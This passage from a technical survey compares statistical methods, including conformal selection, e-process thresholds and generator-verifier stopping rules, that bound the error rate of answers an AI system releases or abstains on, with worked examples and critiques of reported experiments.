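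The same constraint can cover two models, where the second receives the questions the first is too uncertain to answer. Suppose the first model releases 300 answers, 9 of them wrong, and the second releases 100, 15 of them wrong. The combined error rate is 6%, well within a 10% cap, but people who get an answer from the second model get a wrong one 15% of the time.

Conformal Alignment selects answers from a batch and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected answers that are wrong. It trains a predictor of answer quality and compares each new answer with calibration answers known to be bad. Suppose 39 of 999 calibration answers are bad and have a predicted quality at least as high as a new answer's. The new answer's p-value is then 40/1,000, or 0.04. In a batch of 100, one would expect about four bad answers with predicted quality this high. If 40 answers have a p-value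 of 0.04 or lower, an estimated four of them, or 10%, are bad, so the method can select all 40 when the false discovery rate limit is 10%.

The false discovery rate counts a batch with no selections as having no errors. This convention makes little difference in large batches that always yield many selections, but it changes the meaning of the bound when each batch contains a single task, as the discussion of adaptive loops below explains.

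SAFER returns a set of candidate answers instead of one. It uses calibration questions to estimate how many samples the model must draw for the set to contain an admissible answer often enough to meet a target. If even the maximum number of samples cannot meet the target, SAFER abstains. Otherwise it filters the samples by uncertainty. For example, if the target allows 10% of questions to have no admissible answer, but the model finds none for 15% of questions even at the maximum, no allowed number of samples meets the target. These questions resemble infeasible tasks, but the target limits their share of all questions, not how often SAFER releases answers to them.

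### When no threshold passes

A cap can be out of reach for several reasons. The simplest is a shortage of data. Conformal risk control, another method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, allows for the unseen case by assuming that it has the worst possible loss. With losses between 0 and 1, it accepts a setting if

(sum of calibration losses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With fewer than nine calibration cases, this condition fails at α = 10% even if every loss is zero. At α = 1%, it fails with fewer than 99. When there are too few cases, the only safe setting is to always abstain, since abstaining cannot cause a loss.

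More data does not help if the score ranks answers badly. If 15% of answers are wrong at every level of confidence, no threshold brings the selective risk below 15%. A threshold also cannot help a system that has to answer every question, because its selective risk is its overall error rate.

The condition above also assumes that a stricter setting never increases the loss, but selective risk can violate this assumption. If two of ten released answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes one correct answer, the error rate rises from 20% to about 22%. Methods for selective risk therefore need a separate argument, such as the tests in Learn then Test.

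### Learning the threshold during use

A fixed threshold can become unsafe when the operator updates the model. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) adjusts the threshold during use. Its example is a hospital that updates its own medical question-answering model every week. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail a set of checks, and this limit applies to the hospital's own stream of answers at every point in time.

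The method keeps an e-process for each of 15 candidate thresholds. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that releasing answers at that threshold gives an error rate of α or more. Every answer that the threshold would release changes its evidence, even if the gate actually withheld the answer. The factor is

1 − λ(W − α),

where W is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and λ is the size of the bet. With α = 20% and λ = 0.25, a correct answer multiplies the evidence by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.80. If 20% of answers are wrong, the average factor is exactly 1. If only 10% are wrong, the evidence typically reaches 300 after about 264 answers.

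In the basic version, certification requires a level of 300 with 15 thresholds and δ = 0.10. The gate then uses the most permissive certified threshold. The actual method adjusts λ in response to earlier results.

The resulting guarantee is looser than the hospital's contract. With probability at least 1 − 2δ (80% at δ = 0.10), the selective risk stays below α plus a margin at all times. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of released answers, so it is widest at the start.

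The method also requires checking whether answers were correct, including those it withheld. Checking only released answers keeps the current threshold valid but provides no evidence for a more permissive one. If checking every answer is impractical, the operator can check a random sample and give each result more weight. If the operator checks one answer in ten, certifying a threshold takes about ten times as long.

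The method is most useful when the check's verdict arrives after release, for instance from a human reviewer. If the check is quick enough to run before release, as the hospital's automatic checks might well be, the operator can block every answer that fails it. The guarantee covers only errors that the check detects. If reviewers miss a third of wrong answers, a measured error rate of 5% means a true rate of 7.5%.

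Khosravi and Huo make three further assumptions. Each model update may use only past rounds, a more permissive threshold must not have a lower error rate, and a threshold that was safe when certified must remain safe. The basic version never withdraws a certification, so it would keep releasing answers even if the model got worse. Another version restarts at fixed intervals and limits how far the model may deteriorate between restarts. After each restart, it takes about 100 to 400 rounds to certify a threshold again.

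### How Conformal Selective Acting performed

Khosravi and Huo first tested the method on recorded answers to eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions. The table compares it with a fixed threshold from Learn then Test on three of these sets.

| Questions | Limit | Wrong if all released | Conformal Selective Acting: released / wrong among released | Learn then Test: released / wrong among released |
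|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical) | 20% | 31.5% | 39.4% / 11.4% | 24.3% / 6.9% |
| CaseHOLD (legal) | 25% | 34.0% | 49.8% / 20.3% | 15.0% / 7.8% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 5% | 5.0% | 71.7% / 2.6% | 9.0% / 0.3% |

No violations occurred in 480 test streams, counted after the first 500 released answers. But each stream was 30 shuffled passes through the same answers, so after a few passes the method had already learned whether almost every answer it was about to release was correct. The results show that the procedure works on stable, repeated data, but they are weaker evidence that it would work in a hospital that receives new questions every day.

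In a second experiment, the models were fine-tuned between rounds. On HEAD-QA, a set of questions from Spanish healthcare exams, the method released nothing at error limits of 20% and 25%. At 30%, it released 90.9% of answers, of which 27.2% were wrong. Releasing every answer would have given an error rate of 28.5%, already below the limit, so the method contributed little at that limit.

On competition mathematics problems with a 40% limit on the error rate, the final rate was 32.2%, but the running rate peaked at 57.7% in at least one stream. Khosravi and Huo count no violations because they compare the rate with the limit plus the margin. They also exclude the first 500 releases, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that an early cluster of failures would itself breach the hospital's contract.

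The same experiment shows how unevenly a limit on selective risk can protect users.

| Difficulty | Model accuracy | Share released | Wrong among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 89% | 88% | 11% |
| Level 2 | 70% | 83% | 27% |
| Level 3 | 61% | 65% | 31% |
| Level 4 | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| Level 5 | 26% | 6% | 49% |

The gate was stricter on harder problems, but almost half of the answers it released at the highest difficulty level were wrong. Lower error rates at the easier levels kept the overall error rate below 40%.

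Khosravi and Huo also changed the order of the questions, for example by putting the easy ones first. Their method never exceeded the limit in 16 such settings, but it released nothing in nine of them. This conflicts with their claim that it was the only method to stay within the limit and release answers in every setting. Learn then Test exceeded the limit in four of the settings and released nothing in ten.

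Random checking gave more mixed results. In a test with 2,000 rounds and 20 streams, the number of streams with violations rose from one with full checking to six when the operator checked one answer in ten. The share of answers released fell from 92.8% to 46.7%. If δ was 0.10, as in the main experiments, the guarantee allows violations in up to 20% of streams, or four in 20. Six streams with violations is not strong evidence against the guarantee, but the abstract's claim of zero violations does not cover this test.

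### Stopping a loop at an acceptable proposal

Conformal Selective Acting makes one decision per question, but the pipelines discussed so far produce a series of candidates for the same task, each influenced by the scores of earlier ones. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) addresses this case. Its procedure runs until it has accepted a chosen number of candidates, and it bounds the expected share of those that are wrong.

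The null hypothesis in each round is that the current candidate is wrong. The procedure compares its recent scores with those of wrong candidates from the same round of earlier runs. A model trained on labelled runs gives each set of scores a weight, which is higher if the scores look more like those of a correct candidate. If there are N earlier wrong candidates, the e-value is

(N + 1) · weight of the new candidate / total weight of all N + 1 candidates.

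Suppose 99 earlier wrong candidates each have a weight of 1, and the new candidate has a weight of 25. The e-value is 100 × 25/124, or about 20. If the new candidate is also wrong, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 weights, so the expected e-value is at most 1.

Cho and Sun multiply evidence across rounds, which requires a valid bet after every possible history. Hegazy and colleagues keep the rounds separate, so each e-value only has to be valid on average over histories. The generator can repeat the same convincing mistake ten times without violating this assumption. However, each candidate needs much stronger evidence. With ten rounds and α = 10% divided equally among them, a single candidate needs an e-value of 100. If several candidates have high e-values, the procedure can accept them together at a lower threshold.

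This level is often unattainable because an e-value cannot exceed N + 1, so Hegazy and colleagues use a second set of labelled runs to determine how far they can lower the level. Here too, a looser setting does not always cause more errors. With a looser setting, the pipeline might accept a correct candidate in round 3, when under a stricter one it would have continued and accepted a wrong candidate in round 8. They calibrate by scanning the settings from loosest to strictest and choosing the first that would pass regardless of the new run's outcome.

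The procedure needs a correctness label for every round of the logged runs, but none during use. New runs must also come from the same distribution as the logged ones. Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since real data often change over time. The final guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets.

In a simulation with 50 rounds, the score gradually began to favour wrong candidates. Each of 20 repetitions used 100 labelled runs to compute e-values, 500 to adjust the level and 350 for testing. At α = 10%, the average error was 8.2%. A simpler calibration method gave 8.5%, so the new method made little difference at this level. These figures do not show how often the procedure accepted anything.

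The second experiment concerned protein design. Two generators proposed protein structures around a fixed functional part, and a fast prediction model scored them. A design counted as correct if it matched the prediction of a slower model, AlphaFold 3, which did not require making the protein in a laboratory. Each generator produced 300 runs of 30 rounds. At higher values of α, the procedure returned more designs and made more errors, but asking for more designs per run barely changed the error rate.

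The 300 runs came from only ten design tasks, with 30 variations of each. For each test run, the labelled runs therefore included other variations of the same task. The experiment provides little evidence on whether the error limit would hold for a task outside those ten.

### False first acceptance and false release

When the procedure stops after one accepted candidate, it bounds the probability of a false first acceptance. This probability is measured over all runs, including those that end without an acceptance, so it corresponds to the released-and-wrong rate. In the invented example with 900 infeasible tasks, that rate was only 4.9%, although 39% of the released outputs were wrong.

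Khosravi and Huo show the same gap with an older method that controls errors over all rounds. In a simulation with a limit of 10%, the method's error rate was 4.2% over all rounds but 14.7% among released answers.

False first acceptance also differs from false release. Releasing a faulty early program for a feasible task counts only as a false first acceptance. Releasing output for an infeasible task counts as both, but the false first acceptance rate is a share of all tasks, while the false release rate is a share of infeasible tasks. A 5% limit on false first acceptance therefore allows the gate to release output on up to one in six infeasible tasks if 30% of tasks are infeasible, and on all of them if only 5% are.

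If a share π0 of tasks is infeasible, a limit of α on false first acceptance implies a limit of α/π0 on false release, but the converse does not hold.

Cho and Sun's MBPP+ results show how much the choice of error affects what an operator can certify. The table uses the single-step rule at α = 0.20, which released 149 programs, six of them wrong, on 178 tasks.

| Error | Observed | 95% upper limit |
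|---|---|---|
| False first acceptance | 6/178 = 3.4% | 6.5% |
| Selective risk | 6/149 = 4.0% | 7.8% |
| False release | 2/30 = 6.7% | 19.5% |

On this mix of tasks, an operator could certify the simple rule at 10% for either of the first two errors, but not for false release. Much of the difference comes from sample size, because only 30 tasks count towards the false-release rate. Anyone who expects a similar mix and cares about released errors has little reason to accumulate evidence over several rounds.

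### Abstention without a bound

Many systems abstain because of their training or instructions. This worked well for the solver trained in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, but less well for the coding agents that Gloaguen and colleagues allowed to abstain. Neither approach bounds the error rate on new tasks.

A fair comparison between such systems has to match their coverage. Suppose a prompted model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 48 wrong, an error rate of 8%, while a model with a confidence threshold answers 800 and gets 80 wrong, or 10%. If the second model's threshold is raised until it also answers 600, and only 30 of those answers are wrong, its error rate is 5%, lower than the prompted model's. Differences at equal coverage can be large. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet experiment, the error rate at 60% coverage was 10% when answers were selected by the network's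 highest class score, and more than 20% when they were selected by how much its output varied under random changes.

An operator can bound the error rate among answers released by a trained or prompted system by testing it after all changes are complete. If 6 of 200 released answers are wrong, the upper limit is again 5.8%. A new prompt or another round of training requires a new test. Unlike an instruction, a confidence threshold gives the operator a way to make the system more cautious if the limit is too high.

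### Labels, exchangeability and the task mix

The methods differ in what the operator must label and how much the incoming tasks may change.

| Method | Error bounded | Labels needed | Condition on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv, Learn then Test, COIN | Selective risk | Correctness of calibration answers | Same distribution, including the mix |
| LEC | Selective risk, for one or two models | Correctness of each model's calibration answers | Exchangeable with calibration questions |
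| Conformal Alignment | Expected share of wrong answers in a selected batch | Quality of calibration answers | Exchangeable with calibration questions |
| SAFER | Share of questions whose returned set has no admissible answer | Admissibility of sampled answers | Exchangeable with calibration questions |
| Conformal Selective Acting | Selective risk over time, plus a margin | Correctness of all answers or a random sample during use | May change if certified thresholds stay safe |
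| Valid Stopping | Expected share of wrong candidates among those accepted | Correctness of every round in logged runs | Runs exchangeable with logged runs |
| Whole-trajectory calibration | False-release probability | Feasibility of calibration tasks | Same distribution of infeasible tasks, but the mix may change |

Labels for selective risk take much less work to collect. Certifying a 5% limit requires 59 released programs if none are wrong, and at the single-step rule's coverage on MBPP+, about 70 tasks would supply them. Finding 59 infeasible tasks in the same benchmark would take about 350 tasks, plus any extra runs needed to label them.
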